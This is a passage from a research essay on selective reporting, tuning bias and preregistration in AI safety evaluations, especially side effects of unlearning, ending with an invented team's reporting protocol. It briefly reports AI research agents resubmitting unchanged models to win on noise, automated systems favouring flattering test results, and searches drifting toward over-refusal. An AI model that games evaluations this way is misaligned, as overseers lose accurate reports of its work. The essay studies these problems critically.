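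*The AI-Enabled Scientific Frontier* (2026) tested for selective reporting and found no evidence of it. Across 1,122 cases in which an AI method replaced an existing scientific one, researchers did not report computing costs significantly more often when the AI method performed better (p = 0.814). But researchers who report selectively would leave out high costs, so the test would miss the practice unless cost and performance were correlated.

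Selective reporting may be hard to detect from the finished paper alone. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) studied AI systems that carry out a research project and write it up. A language model judged whether each project contained flaws such as reporting only favourable experiments. It was right 51% of the time when given only the final paper, which is about chance, and 74% of the time when also given the logs and code.

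### Four benchmarks out of twelve

Without direct evidence, we can still estimate how much selective reporting could change a paper's results. Suppose an intervention truly lowers a model's score by 2 points on each of twelve benchmarks. Each measured change also includes independent random noise with a standard deviation of 2 points, as it would on a test of about 175 questions if 7% of the answers changed. The researchers run all twelve benchmarks and report only the best four results.

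Among twelve draws from a standard normal distribution, the four largest have an expected average of 1.02. The expected average change in the paper is therefore

−2 + 2 × 1.02 ≈ 0.

The paper would show no loss on the four benchmarks it reported, while the eight unreported benchmarks would show an average loss of 3 points. If the researchers had picked the same four before running any benchmarks, they would have expected to find the true loss of 2 points.

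Larger tests help in this case. With sixteen times as many questions per benchmark, the noise shrinks to 0.5 points and the best four show an average loss of 1.5. But real side effects are uneven, as the virology scores showed. Suppose the twelve true losses are 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 points, which also average 2:

| True losses | Noise (standard deviation) | Average change, all twelve | Average change, best four |
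| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 on every benchmark | 2 | −2.0 | 0.0 |
| 2 on every benchmark | 0.5 | −2.0 | −1.5 |
| 2 on every benchmark | 0 | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| From 0 to 6 | 0 | −2.0 | 0.0 |

In the last row, every published number is exactly right and would hold in any replication. Adding questions only makes it easier to find the four benchmarks that the intervention didn't affect.

The calculation assumes that the noise on each benchmark is independent of the noise on the others. But an unlucky training run may lower all twelve scores together, and researchers can't remove that loss by choosing which benchmarks to report. If half of the noise variance in the first row were shared, the best four benchmarks would show an average loss of about 0.6 points instead of none.

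### How often a few datasets flatter a method

Researchers who forecast or classify time series have used real data to show how selective reporting can mislead. *The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018) describes a deliberately bad method that discards the first quarter of every series before comparing them. The method beats the baseline on all twenty datasets chosen from the archive, but it is plainly no improvement on the full archive. The paper also cites a published study that used 48 of the archive's 85 datasets, and points out that an outsider can't tell whether such a choice was made before or after seeing the results.

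Roque, Soares and colleagues (2024), in *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*, measured how much the choice of datasets can affect which forecasting method looks best. They ran thirteen methods on thirteen datasets and ranked the methods on subsets of those datasets. By choosing the right four datasets, a typical number for a paper in that field, a researcher could rank any of six methods first and any of ten in the top three. Using six datasets instead of three cut the risk of misidentifying the best method by about 40%.

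These figures show only how much opportunity there is for selective reporting. Roque and colleagues did not examine why any published paper used the datasets it did, and they use "cherry-picking" for random choices of unrepresentative datasets as well as deliberate ones. Their result also concerns rankings, whereas a side-effect claim is about the size of a loss. The result applies to side effects to the extent that an intervention damages some abilities and spares others, and most of the evidence on unlearning suggests that unlearning does this.

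### Twenty-seven private models

A well-documented case of unpublished results in AI is Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that rates models by asking users which of two anonymous answers they prefer. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the organisers let some companies test several versions of a model privately and choose which to publish. The paper counted 27 private versions from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release. The researchers could not see those versions' final scores, so they can't say how much Meta gained from the choice.

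To find out what a company could gain, the team entered two identical copies of a Cohere model in the leaderboard. Several of the team work for Cohere, which competes with Meta. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. The gap was within the margin of error, so a company that published only the higher score would have gained those places by luck. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

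Choosing among versions of a model is less misleading than choosing among tests. The version with the highest score probably is somewhat better, and users benefit if the company releases it, whereas picking the four benchmarks with the best results does not improve the model.

### Tuning until MMLU recovers

Researchers can report every test they ran and still bias the result if they used one of those tests to choose the model. Suppose unlearning lowers a model's MMLU score by four points. The researcher raises the weight on the retain loss, lowers the learning rate, stops training earlier, and keeps adjusting until the score recovers. This tuning, which most people would consider good practice, makes MMLU a training target even though no MMLU question entered the loss function. The recovered score is then a poorer guide to abilities the researcher wasn't tracking.

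Researchers can often choose from many settings. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026), a comparison of unlearning methods for models that handle images as well as text, covers 150 configurations of ten methods, including 3 for gradient ascent and 27 each for NPO and RMU. Suppose 27 settings lower MMLU by 3 points on average, with a standard deviation of 1, and lower some untested ability by similar amounts, with a correlation of 0.5 between the two losses. If the losses follow a normal distribution, the setting with the best MMLU score would be about two standard deviations better than average, so it would lose about 1 point on MMLU. It would lose about 2 points on the untested ability, because only half of the improvement carries over. Choosing this setting reduces both losses, but the published loss would be half the unpublished one. If the two losses were uncorrelated, the expected loss on the untested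 ability would remain 3 points.

Sometimes one model scores better than another on MMLU but worse on harmless questions that follow a hazardous one. This happened when Ling and colleagues reversed the sign in their unlearning method. A search guided by MMLU would have picked the version that did far worse on those harmless questions.

Authors often describe this kind of tuning openly. *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset* (2025) ranks settings by a score that combines forgetting with the change in scores on general benchmarks, including a small version of MMLU. It then tests the top three settings on the full MMLU and reports their average. This is fairer than reporting only the best one, and the paper also gives scores for MMLU subjects close to the unlearning target. But the search had already favoured settings that did well on MMLU-type questions.

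Stopping rules can have a similar effect. In its MUSE experiments, *SEPS* (2025) follows earlier work by stopping unlearning after ten epochs, or sooner if the score on retained material falls below that of a model retrained without the forget set. Stopping early protects the model, but it also limits how bad that score can look in the results table.

Some teams choose their settings on one set of data and score the final model on another. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) chooses its settings on training data only. *LLM unbranding* (2026), which makes models forget commercial brands, chooses them on a separate validation set and then scores the final model on the full test. This stops researchers from picking settings that happen to do well on the test questions, but the search still favours settings that do well on the kinds of question in the validation set. In *LLM unbranding*,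 that set checks retained abilities with 100 general instructions and 20 questions about world facts, so the search does not directly protect abilities outside them.

Dorna and colleagues tune methods on a combination of forgetting and utility scores, and they call it an open question whether the final ranking must use different measures. A claim about side effects should rest on at least one measure that was not used in tuning, because otherwise every published score has helped to choose the model. Thaker and colleagues describe a related problem with benchmarks that have no held-out questions, where anyone designing a filter has to look at the test questions.

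### When AI agents run the search

Automated research makes this kind of selection much faster. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents propose 1,601 training methods to reduce ten failures, such as deception and sycophancy, in small open models. With so many candidates, the methods that score best will tend to benefit from any side effect that the search doesn't penalise, so the choice of side-effect measures matters a great deal.

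In the main runs, those measures were 300 questions from MMLU, 200 school maths problems from GSM8K and 200 instructions from IFEval. The evaluator rejected a method only if its 95% interval on one of these tests lay entirely below the original model's. Chen and colleagues estimate that a method's score had to fall by more than roughly 11 to 13 points for it to be rejected. An ordinary significance test on 200 questions would detect a fall of about 10 points.

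The winning methods used much of this allowance. IFEval scores fell for all ten, and for five they fell by 9.5 to 12.0 points. MMLU scores held steady or rose for eight methods, and GSM8K scores did so for seven, though one method lost 10 points on GSM8K. If the methods had no real effect on instruction following, the chance of all ten IFEval scores falling would be 1 in 1,024. That figure overstates the evidence, because several runs shared a base model and all used the same prompts, but a real loss is still the natural explanation. The abstract describes the methods as "largely preserving general capability". An appendix gives the losses and explains that the check "rules out a collapse rather than certifying that capability is unchanged".

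Chen and colleagues protected their safety results from selection better than their capability results. They hid one safety benchmark from the agents, used it to choose among the leading methods, and then ran a separate behavioural audit that played no part in the choice. The capability scores they report come from the same 700 questions they had used to screen every method.

The description of the main evaluation does not list a test for over-refusal. A follow-up experiment on jailbreaks kept an over-refusal limit "unchanged", which suggests that the main jailbreak run had one too. In the follow-up, methods rejected for over-refusal had closed 80% of the gap to a perfect score on HarmBench, a test of harmful compliance, compared with 29% for accepted methods. The most extreme model complied with only 6% of harmless requests. Without the limit, the search would have rewarded models for refusing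 nearly everything.

Chen and colleagues also ran week-long searches on two larger models, scoring ten kinds of harm together and setting an explicit limit on over-refusal. The highest safety score on GLM-4-32B was 48.0, but that model refused too much to pass. The best model that passed scored 21.6. The limit was 1.024 on a scale from 1 (no unjustified refusals) to 10, and the winner's 95% interval ran from 1.024 to 1.071, so it passed with no margin. The winner on Qwen2.5-72B passed by 0.001. These amounts of over-refusal are tiny, but they illustrate how a long search ends up at whatever limit the researchers set. A side effect that nobody measures has no such limit, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their methods may harm unmeasured capabilities.

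Some agents also selected results by resubmitting an unchanged model in the hope that noise would improve its score. A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 attempts as cheating, and 26 of these involved such resubmissions. One agent called it "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". The researchers excluded these attempts.

Luo and colleagues found a subtler form of selection after seeing the results, built into two automated research systems from 2025. They gave each system's selection mechanism five candidate experiments and reversed the order of the test scores, leaving the training and validation scores unchanged. The mechanisms favoured experiments with strong test scores even when the other results were weak. Luo and colleagues did not find the systems deliberately reporting only the more flattering of two metrics.

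### Convention, cost and reviewers

Most gaps in side-effect testing come from following convention, not from selective reporting. Thaker and colleagues note that most unlearning papers keep to the metrics that came with each benchmark, despite repeated calls for more complex ones. A team that does this never learns how its model would have done on a near-neighbour test, so it has no bad result to hide. Using the usual tests also lets readers compare a new method with older ones. One of Luo and colleagues' automated systems took the first four benchmarks on the list in 82% of the runs where it chose any, which is a poor way to choose but doesn't favour good results.

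Running time is another ordinary reason. Chen and colleagues kept their capability tests small partly so that they could rerun them in minutes for every new method. Reviewers may also ask for an extra benchmark after the authors have finished. The authors then add an outcome after seeing their main results, but without knowing how the new one will turn out.

Authors do publish unfavourable results. Li and colleagues reported the virology score, and Kumar and colleagues reported the MMLU losses from their safety training. Selection is easier to see in what authors emphasise, because they normally write the abstract after they know the results. The abstract by You and colleagues left out the model on which their repair failed. Critics of unlearning have an incentive to emphasise failures, and Ko and colleagues' abstract led with the failure rate from their search for failures. These examples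 show that selective emphasis happens, but nobody has counted how often.

Convention probably explains most of the missing tests, and tuning on the published measure is the best-documented form of selection. An auditor could use public models to find out whether teams also drop bad results. Many papers on WMDP no longer report MT-Bench, the conversation test that revealed the damage done by SCRUB. The auditor could run MT-Bench on the models released with those papers and on models from papers that do report it. If the unreported scores were clearly worse for similar methods, convention and cost would be unlikely to explain all the omissions.

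## Do registration and registered reports work, and can AI research use them?

To find out whether a team dropped a bad result, a reader needs a dated record of what the team planned to measure. Medicine and psychology use three kinds of record, which fix different things and have different people checking them:

| Record | What it fixes | Who checks it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trial registration | The trial's existence, its design and its main outcomes | Editors check that an entry exists, and anyone may compare it with the article |
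| Preregistration | Hypotheses, measures, exclusions and statistical analyses | A website stamps the date, but nobody has to read the plan |
| Registered report | The same plan, and the journal's promise to publish | Reviewers approve the plan and later compare the finished article with it |

Trial registries began partly as a way for patients to find trials, and at first few investigators used them. That changed in 2004, when New York's attorney general sued GSK over unpublished trials of paroxetine, the drug in Study 329, and the main medical journals announced they would publish only registered trials.

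In a registered report, the authors submit their introduction, methods and planned analyses before they collect any data. Reviewers can ask for changes. If they approve, the journal accepts the article in principle and can't later reject it for a negative result. A preregistration binds only the authors, who may still fail to publish a disappointing study.

### What the comparisons show

Kaplan and Irvin (2015) looked at 55 large heart trials. Before 2000, 17 of 30 trials (57%) found a benefit. After 2000, when investigators had to register their trials, only 2 of 25 did (8%). The 95% interval for the drop runs from about 28 to 69 percentage points, so chance is unlikely to explain it. But a before-and-after comparison can't show that registration caused the drop, because other things may have changed at about the same time. Ordinary care may have improved, which would make it harder for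 a new treatment to show a benefit, and funders may have chosen different treatments to test.

Scheel and colleagues (2021) found that 96% of ordinary psychology articles reported support for their hypotheses, compared with 44% of registered reports. However, researchers may choose registered reports when they doubt that an effect exists.

The 96% is suspicious even without the comparison. Suppose a share t of the hypotheses are true, studies detect a true effect with probability w, and 5% of tests of false hypotheses come out positive anyway. The expected share of positive results is

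t·w + 0.05·(1 − t).

With w = 0.8, a common target, the share would be only 80% even if every hypothesis were true. So something must be keeping negative results out of ordinary articles, unless psychologists almost never test a false hypothesis and almost never miss a true one. At the same w, the 44% in registered reports would mean about half the hypotheses were true, which is believable.

The evidence for preregistration without a journal's review is weaker. Toth and colleagues (2021) found significant results in 48% of preregistered studies and 66% of others. Van den Akker and colleagues (2023) found about the same proportion of significant results in both groups. However, nearly half of the hypotheses they counted never appeared in the article's introduction or discussion, and authors may have less reason to select results for those hypotheses. In economics, Brodeur and colleagues (2024)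 found fewer signs of selective analysis in preregistered trials whose authors had also filed an analysis plan.

These studies mostly concern whether a hypothesis held up. Harms are closer to the side effects of a safety intervention, and Xu, Fan and Furuya-Kanamori (2024), in *Harm effects in non-registered versus registered randomized controlled trials of medications*, studied them directly. Their team started from 629 meta-analyses of drug harms, which covered 10,069 trials, counting a trial again each time it appeared. They classed a trial as registered on time if its entry dated from before the trial or within a month of its start. They then formed small groups of trials that matched on the drug, dose, comparison treatment, length of treatment, blinding and other features, and compared the odds ratios for harm within each group:

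| Comparison | Trials | Ratio of odds ratios | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unregistered against registered on time | 212 | 0.82 | 0.68 to 0.98 |
| Registered late against registered on time | 342 | 0.75 | 0.66 to 0.86 |
| Registered late against unregistered | 249 | 1.02 | 0.85 to 1.23 |

A ratio of 0.75 means that if trials registered on time found an odds ratio of 2 for some harm from a drug, similar trials registered late would find an odds ratio of 1.5. Late registration was no better than none, as one would expect if a plan constrains researchers only when they write it before seeing the data.

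The matching couldn't remove differences between the investigators. Teams that register on time may also question patients about harms more carefully, and Xu and colleagues had too little information to adjust for the investigators' experience or the funder's role. The subgroup results are also hard to reconcile. For unregistered trials, the shortfall in reported harms appeared only in trials with fewer than 500 patients, but for trials registered late it was greatest in the larger trials. Neither kind of trial showed a significant shortfall in Europe and North America. The conclusion that registration "had a beneficial effect" on the reporting of harms therefore goes further than the design allows.

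To settle whether registration works, someone would have to randomly assign research teams to register or not, then follow their work for years. Few scientists would agree to that. The experiment would be easier to run with AI agents that carry out whole research projects, but the result might not hold for people.

### Vague plans and ignored plans

Critics say that a plan can be too vague to constrain anyone, and that authors can ignore a precise one. Preregistrations do often leave out important details of the methods or analysis, and reviewers seldom read them. COMPare found that trial investigators often depart from their plans without saying so.

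A plan for an unlearning paper could easily be too vague. If a team wrote only "We will check general capabilities on standard benchmarks", it could run twelve benchmarks and publish the best four. That plan also doesn't specify whether virology gets its own score or how large a loss would count as damage.

Registration is still useful, though these failures limit what it can do. COMPare could identify undeclared changes only because the investigators had left a record. A record doesn't stop authors from switching outcomes, but it may discourage them if they expect someone to check. The best reason to prefer registered reports to an unchecked, dated file is that they give reviewers the job of checking.

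### Early attempts in machine learning

NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, hosted workshops on preregistration in 2020 and 2021. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams describe these as small initiatives that drew few submissions compared with the main conferences.

Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2023), in *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling*, designed a pre-registration form for researchers who train predictive models. They show why one might be needed with an example from earlier work on predicting how far social media posts would spread. A model that predicted whether a post would get at least ten re-posts was right nearly 100% of the time, because few posts get that many. When the task was to predict the number of re-posts, the model explained about 35% of the variation. A researcher who tried both tasks could publish only the first result.

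The form has two parts. Before training, researchers record the question, the outcome, the data, the measure of success and the methods they will compare against. They can then try as many models as they like. Before testing, they record the final model and its settings, any changes to the first part, and whether they have already looked at the test data.

Six PhD students tried the form in 90-minute sessions, using survey data to predict depression in teenagers. Several needed reminders to commit to one option. One student came to prefer a different way of filling in missing answers but kept to the plan. When interviewers asked what they would do if test accuracy was lower than expected, half described going back to the test data, for example to see whether a smaller model did better, even though they had just heard why the form existed. We can't tell from six students in one department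 how common this is.

The two-part form would suit unlearning research. A team could tune its method freely, freeze the model, record which side-effect tests it would run, and then run them once.

### Thirty-one choices and 2,430 experiments

In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) argues for preregistering studies that treat language models like participants in a psychology experiment. The paper, presented at the machine learning conference ICML, lists 31 choices that researchers can adjust until they get the result they want. The choices fall into seven groups: the model, its tools and surroundings, the prompt, the experimental design, the processing of responses, the analysis and the reporting.

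Many of these choices also arise in side-effect tests. For example, a model that has undergone unlearning may reply to a harmless question with gibberish, so the software finds no answer to score. Researchers can count the reply as wrong, ask again or leave it out, but leaving it out hides the damage the test is supposed to measure.

To show how much the choices can matter, Vaccaro tested language models for anchoring, the tendency of a number that someone has just seen to pull their next estimate towards it. The simulation crossed nine models, three system prompts, three distances between the anchor and a reasonable answer, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers:

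9 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 5 × 2 = 2,430 specifications.

A specification is one complete set of choices. A specification curve plots the result of every specification from smallest to largest, so readers see the whole range instead of one selected result. On the index used here, 0 means no anchoring, and people typically score between 0.3 and 0.6. The models' scores ranged from below 0, where the estimate moved away from the anchor, to above 1. A researcher could therefore pick three models that agreed and present them as evidence of a general effect.

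The full range exaggerates the danger for a typical study. Each specification covers one model and one question, and a real paper would probably average over several questions, which would narrow the spread. Some of the variation may also reflect real differences between models. The outlier rule is the only choice researchers can make after collecting all the answers, and it doubles the number of specifications from 1,215 to 2,430. Vaccaro offers the simulation as an illustration and takes no position on whether language models show anchoring.

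The proposed preregistration template asks for:

- the exact model version, its settings, the date of access and the full text of every prompt;
- the history of pilot work, including how many prompts and models the researchers tried;
- the primary outcome, the statistical test and the rule for interpreting it;
- the treatment of refusals and unreadable answers, and the prompt and version of any model that acts as a judge;
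- every model and prompt variant in a planned robustness check, with a commitment to report them all;
- a statement that data collection has not begun.

Researchers can also register rules for adapting a study, such as giving the model more context if its accuracy in a pilot is below 20%. If they worry that any single specification is arbitrary, they can register a set of specifications and a rule for combining the results.

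### Sixty thousand registered evaluations

The fullest worked example in AI safety is *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026), by David Gringras, a doctor studying public health at Harvard. He asked whether a model's safety scores hold when the model runs inside a scaffold, a program that calls the model one or more times to handle a task. This is much like asking whether a safety intervention has side effects, because developers add scaffolds for reasons other than safety and hope that safety stays the same.

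The study ran six models on four benchmarks, covering social bias (BBQ), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), sycophancy, and refusals (XSTest and OR-Bench). Each model answered directly and through three scaffolds. ReAct lets the model reason in steps with a few simple tools. The critic scaffold has a second copy of the model review the answer. Map-reduce splits a question into parts, has the model answer them separately and combines the answers. Gringras registered the hypotheses, scoring rules and an equivalence margin of ±2 points before collecting the data, then analysed 60,112 responses.

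Under the registered rule, a scaffold counts as equivalent to direct use if the whole 90% interval for the change lies within the margin. These are the changes in the share of safe responses, in percentage points:

| Benchmark | ReAct | Critic | Map-reduce |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All four together | −0.8 | −0.8 | −7.3 |
| Social bias | −0.21 | −7.55 | −8.31 |
| Misconceptions | +0.63 | +4.13 | −19.35 |
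| Sycophancy | +0.28 | +2.06 | +0.24 |
| Refusals | −5.24 | −0.48 | +6.68 |

On all four benchmarks together, ReAct and the critic both passed, although their small losses were statistically significant and a significance test alone would have made them look harmful. On the separate benchmarks, only 4 of the 12 comparisons passed. The critic lost more than 7 points on social bias, but averaging the benchmarks largely hid that loss. A team that registered only the pooled comparison would have committed in advance to a misleading figure.

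Averaging over models hid even more variation. Under map-reduce, the share of non-sycophantic answers fell by 16.8 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and rose by 18.8 points for Llama 4, while the average for the five models tested hardly changed.

Gringras had also registered four predictions about particular benchmarks, and only the prediction that the critic would reduce sycophancy held. Gringras expected the critic to increase over-refusal, but the rate rose only from 30.9% to 32.0%, which could be chance. Scaffolds were expected to make no difference on TruthfulQA, but map-reduce did the most damage there. Without a dated plan, an author could have quietly rewritten these predictions to match the results.

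### The same question without its options

The map-reduce losses were partly a measurement problem. When the scaffold split a multiple-choice question into parts, it usually dropped the answer options, so the model answered the parts without them. Restoring the options recovered 40% to 91% of the loss for four models, but none of it for Llama 4.

Gringras therefore asked five models 220 questions in two formats, with the options and without them:

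| Test | With options | Without options | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sycophancy | 33.7 | 53.3 | +19.6 |
| Misconceptions | 79.3 | 85.0 | +5.7 |
| Social bias | 94.3 | 99.2 | +4.8 |
| MMLU | 85.4 | 76.2 | −9.2 |

The format changed these scores by about 5 to 20 points. It also changed which model looked best. GPT-5.2 resisted sycophancy most often with the answer options, and Opus did without them. The differences don't come from format alone, because a program marked the multiple-choice answers and a language model judged the written ones. The experiment was also exploratory. Gringras fixed its design before collecting data but did not register it, and the misconceptions row uses only 30 questions. Even so, if a plan names a benchmark but not its answer format, the choice of format could change the score by more than many of the side effects that papers report.

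The specification curves tested how much the main results depended on other choices. The primary curve combined three sets of benchmarks, three sets of models and two ways of treating unreadable answers, giving 18 specifications. Map-reduce significantly lowered safety in all of them. A broader curve varied nine choices across 384 specifications. Of these, 256 included map-reduce, and the loss was significant in 91% of those. The critic's results were less consistent. The main analysis had found a small loss, but the critic significantly improved safety in 74% of the specifications in the broader curve.

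The scoring of unreadable answers alone could change a result by several points. Gringras found that Opus lost 14.7 points under map-reduce on the multiple-choice tests if unreadable answers counted as unsafe, and 10.7 if they were excluded.

### Mistakes that the plan did and didn't expose

The registration specified that a language model would judge the refusal tests. An earlier version of the paper used a keyword scorer, a program that looked for typical refusal phrases. Gringras later scored the responses in the registered way and compared the two methods. The keyword scorer would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings. For instance, the rate at which intermediate steps leaked information was 39.3% under the keyword scorer and 4.4% under the judge. One result for DeepSeek changed from a fall of 14.2 points to a rise of 3.6 points.

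This is the study's best evidence that registration was worthwhile. Gringras still used a different scorer, but the plan made the departure visible and provided a fixed method to return to in the final version.

Registration could not ensure that the tests measured the right thing. The original plan included 500 questions meant to test sycophancy, but Gringras then realised that they asked for facts about AI, such as whether the model uses self-attention. An addendum to the registration added 500 questions in which the user's stated opinions push the model to agree, and made the original ones a control. Without the addendum, a reader might reasonably have suspected outcome switching.

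The specification curve missed a bug in a smaller side experiment. The scoring program took a single capital letter as the answer, so it treated the pronoun in "I can determine that" as option I. This produced a 48-point gap between two commercial scaffolds, which shrank to 15 points after the fix. Varying the analysis can't expose an error that every version shares, and Gringras found this one by reading the models' responses.

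The final paper lists nine points on which the study departed from the registration at some stage and marks four as resolved. The other five include a configuration error that halved the planned maximum length of answers from scaffolded models, and a broader specification curve that is much smaller than the 1,000 to 2,000 specifications promised. A second registered experiment was meant to use new questions but reused 600 from the main study, and Gringras did not run its registered tests. The paper presents that experiment's results as descriptive.

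Gringras also declares a conflict, since Claude Opus 4.6 was both one of the six models under test and the main model used to build the evaluation software. Opus also checked a sample of the judge's decisions, including some about its own answers. When Opus is excluded from the data, the map-reduce loss shrinks from 7.3 to 5.6 points and remains clear, but the small losses from ReAct and the critic are no longer significant. Opus might still have shaped the prompts or the scoring software in its own favor, so Gringras asks for a replication by an independent team that builds its software with a different model.

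### Cheap runs and early peeks

Horton and colleagues (2023), whom Vaccaro quotes, doubt that preregistration is worthwhile when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that the low cost makes preregistration more necessary, because researchers can try hundreds of versions and report only one. Reviews of published trials are also easy to redo, and researchers now commonly register them for the same reason.

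The reply is right about the need, but because benchmarks are so easy to run, there is a harder problem. A hospital has records of when the first patient entered a trial, but nobody can easily check when a researcher first ran MMLU on an unlearned model. A team could run every benchmark and then register only those with favorable results. The study of drug harms gives some reason to think that a plan written so late would do little good. Vaccaro's template asks researchers to disclose their pilot runs and to state that data collection hasn't begun. Someone who lies about this takes a greater risk than someone who leaves out a benchmark, but the lie would be hard to detect.

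Test questions that the team could not have seen would be a better safeguard. Some methodologists use the word "preregistration" only when researchers can show that they had no access to the data, for example because they must apply to an archive for it. An outside group could do something similar for AI by keeping a set of harmless questions private until the team has registered its plan and frozen its model.

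Publishing the code is a weaker substitute for registration. It lets others repeat the reported experiment, but it usually doesn't show which other prompts, models and tests the researchers tried first. If the team also releases the model, outsiders can run further tests, though they have to guess which tests might matter.

### Fast models and slow reviewers

Commercial models change much faster than drugs. Gringras had to discard 2,000 sycophancy responses because the provider had served Gemini 2.5 Pro in place of the planned Gemini 3 Pro. A plan can state what the researchers will do if a model disappears, but for a registered report they must also wait for reviewers to approve the plan, and the model may be out of date by then. Some registered-report editors shorten the wait by booking reviewers for an agreed submission date.

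This objection is weak for unlearning because researchers still test their methods on old open models such as Zephyr-7B, whose weights don't change while reviewers read a plan.

Another objection is that much AI safety research is exploratory. Researchers often don't know which method will work or what it will damage, and a strict plan might discourage them from following up surprising results. Vaccaro would let them explore freely as long as they label the work as exploratory. Some defenders of preregistration see no reason to preregister such work and instead recommend a dated log of what the researchers tried and when they saw the data.

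Most unlearning papers contain both exploratory and confirmatory work. Inventing the method is exploratory, and nobody needs to register it. The claim that the finished model is otherwise intact is a prediction about its results on tests that the team can choose in advance. Registering only that claim would take little time, and the team could still report any damage it found by accident.

AI venues have done little to encourage this. Gringras still describes preregistration as virtually non-existent in AI safety evaluation. At minimum, Vaccaro wants conferences and journals to ask authors whether they preregistered and, if not, why. Registered reports would require more from a venue, since its reviewers would have to judge a plan without results. They might also prevent some wasted work. If a reviewer had read the sycophancy questions before Gringras collected 12,000 answers to them, the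 reviewer would probably have noticed that the questions were about self-attention.

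## What should a paper on a safety intervention measure and report?

Suppose a small team has developed a new method for unlearning hazardous biology and tried it on an open model with 8 billion parameters. The team and its results are invented. The team's paper will claim that the model lost the dangerous knowledge and little else. The team should write down and date the five-part protocol below before running the final tests.

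| Part of the protocol | Failure it guards against | Support for it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A written boundary between intended and unintended loss | Deciding whether a loss was damage after seeing its size | Recommendation, untested |
| A small common set of outcomes | Picking the benchmarks that came out well | In use in medicine, with uneven uptake; untested for safety interventions |
| Near-neighbour tests | Averages and distant topics that hide local damage | Tested: they found large losses that MMLU missed |
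| An open-ended search by outsiders | Blind spots | Automated searches have found failures; using outsiders is a recommendation |
| A final test set kept out of tuning | Adjusting the method until the published score recovers | Standard in machine learning; partly tested for side effects |

### Drawing the boundary

*PreUnlearn* separates the intended loss of knowledge from damage to the same subject and damage to other subjects. That isn't enough for hazardous biology, where the team has to decide for each virology question whether a loss is intended or counts as damage.

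A team collects 500 virology questions and asks a virologist and a biosecurity specialist to label each one "lose", "keep" or "unsure", working separately and before any unlearning. Both choose "keep" for 400 questions, about topics such as how vaccines produce immunity and how laboratories detect a virus. Both choose "lose" for 40, about topics such as reconstructing viruses. The other 60 form a grey zone, and the team will report the model's score on them without counting a drop as either success or damage.

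The experts also help set the margins, and settle on 5 points for textbook virology. Another team might justify 3 or 8, but it would have to do so before knowing which margin its model could meet.

### A common core, borrowed from medicine

Trials of the same disease often measure different things, which makes their results hard to combine and lets investigators choose flattering outcomes. To address this, the COMET Initiative (Core Outcome Measures in Effectiveness Trials), which began in 2010, promotes core outcome sets. A core outcome set is a list of outcomes that every trial of a condition should measure and report, agreed on by patients, doctors, researchers and others. The initiative's *About COMET* says that the list is a minimum and that researchers should go on exploring other outcomes.

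Core sets can be short. *Comparison of published core outcome sets with outcomes recommended in regulatory guidance* found a median of eight outcomes across 38 sets. Getting people to use them is harder. Hughes, Clarke and Williamson (2021), in *A systematic review finds Core Outcome Set uptake varies widely*, found that the share of trials measuring the full set ranged from 0% for gout to 82% for rheumatoid arthritis. Only 17 of the 337 sets they considered had any study of uptake. Brevity doesn't guarantee use, since a set with a single outcome, for bladder treatment after spinal cord injury, had an uptake of 3%. When one group of researchers asked trial investigators why they had not measured a full set, most said they hadn't known about it.

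Investigators also tend to measure the obvious outcome and skip the rest. In one assessment of chronic pain trials, 99% measured pain and only 7% measured how patients got on with other people. Unlearning researchers have similarly kept WMDP's MMLU test and often dropped its conversation test.

No such set exists for safety interventions. A reasonable first draft would have seven outcomes:

- multiple-choice knowledge, with a score for every subject;
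- maths problems with written answers;
- instruction following;
- harmless requests answered;
- harmful requests refused, outside the intervention's target;
- resistance to false claims by the user;
- readable replies to everyday prompts.

Each item on the list covers a kind of damage that at least one intervention has caused. It is only a proposal, and people who use the models should have a say in it, as patients do in medicine. The list should also stay short. In *Exploring the perspectives of selectors and collecters of trial outcome data*, a British trial investigator complains that "slavish adherence" to core sets makes some lists of outcomes enormously long.

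### Tests for this intervention

The seven common outcomes don't cover everything that unlearning biology might damage, so the team adds three near-neighbour tests. The first uses the 400 virology questions that both experts wanted to keep. The second puts a hazardous question before a harmless one and marks only the answer to the harmless one. The third uses words from the forget texts in other contexts, such as computer viruses. A team that steered a model towards shorter answers would need different tests.

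The number of questions follows from the margin. To give an undamaged model an 80% chance of passing, a test needs about

n = 7.84 × d / m²

questions, where d is the share of answers that change in either direction and m is the margin. With d = 0.12 and m = 0.05, n is about 376. MMLU has only 166 virology questions, so the team could not have relied on it here.

### Outsiders and untouched questions

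Investigators can seldom list every harm in advance. Evans (2011), in *Adverse effects*, makes this point about drugs, where a rare reaction may surprise everyone. The knowledge holes in unlearned models were no easier to foresee. Two researchers from another group therefore spend two days looking for damage in the original and unlearned models, which are labelled A and B so that the researchers don't know which is which.

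The searchers log every prompt, including those that both models handle well, so that readers can judge how common the failures are. They ask only coherent questions that an ordinary user might ask. Thaker and colleagues set similar limits in their tests, excluding random strings of characters and attacks that require access to the model's weights. For each apparent failure, the searchers write 50 new questions of the same kind and ask both models all of them.

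Someone outside the team also holds the final test questions. The team tunes on a separate set and receives its final results only after freezing the weights. The final questions should differ from the tuning questions in style as well as content. Peleg and colleagues used one language model to write their training variants and another to write the evaluation variants, so that a method couldn't gain by adapting to one model's style. MMLU is public, so the team can only agree not to tune on it, which makes the private near-neighbour questions the better safeguard.

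### The reporting table

These are the invented team's results. Scores are percentages, and higher is better except in the first row. The intervals come from comparing the two models question by question.

| Outcome | Questions | Before → after | Loss (95% interval) | Margin | Result | Worst subgroup's loss |
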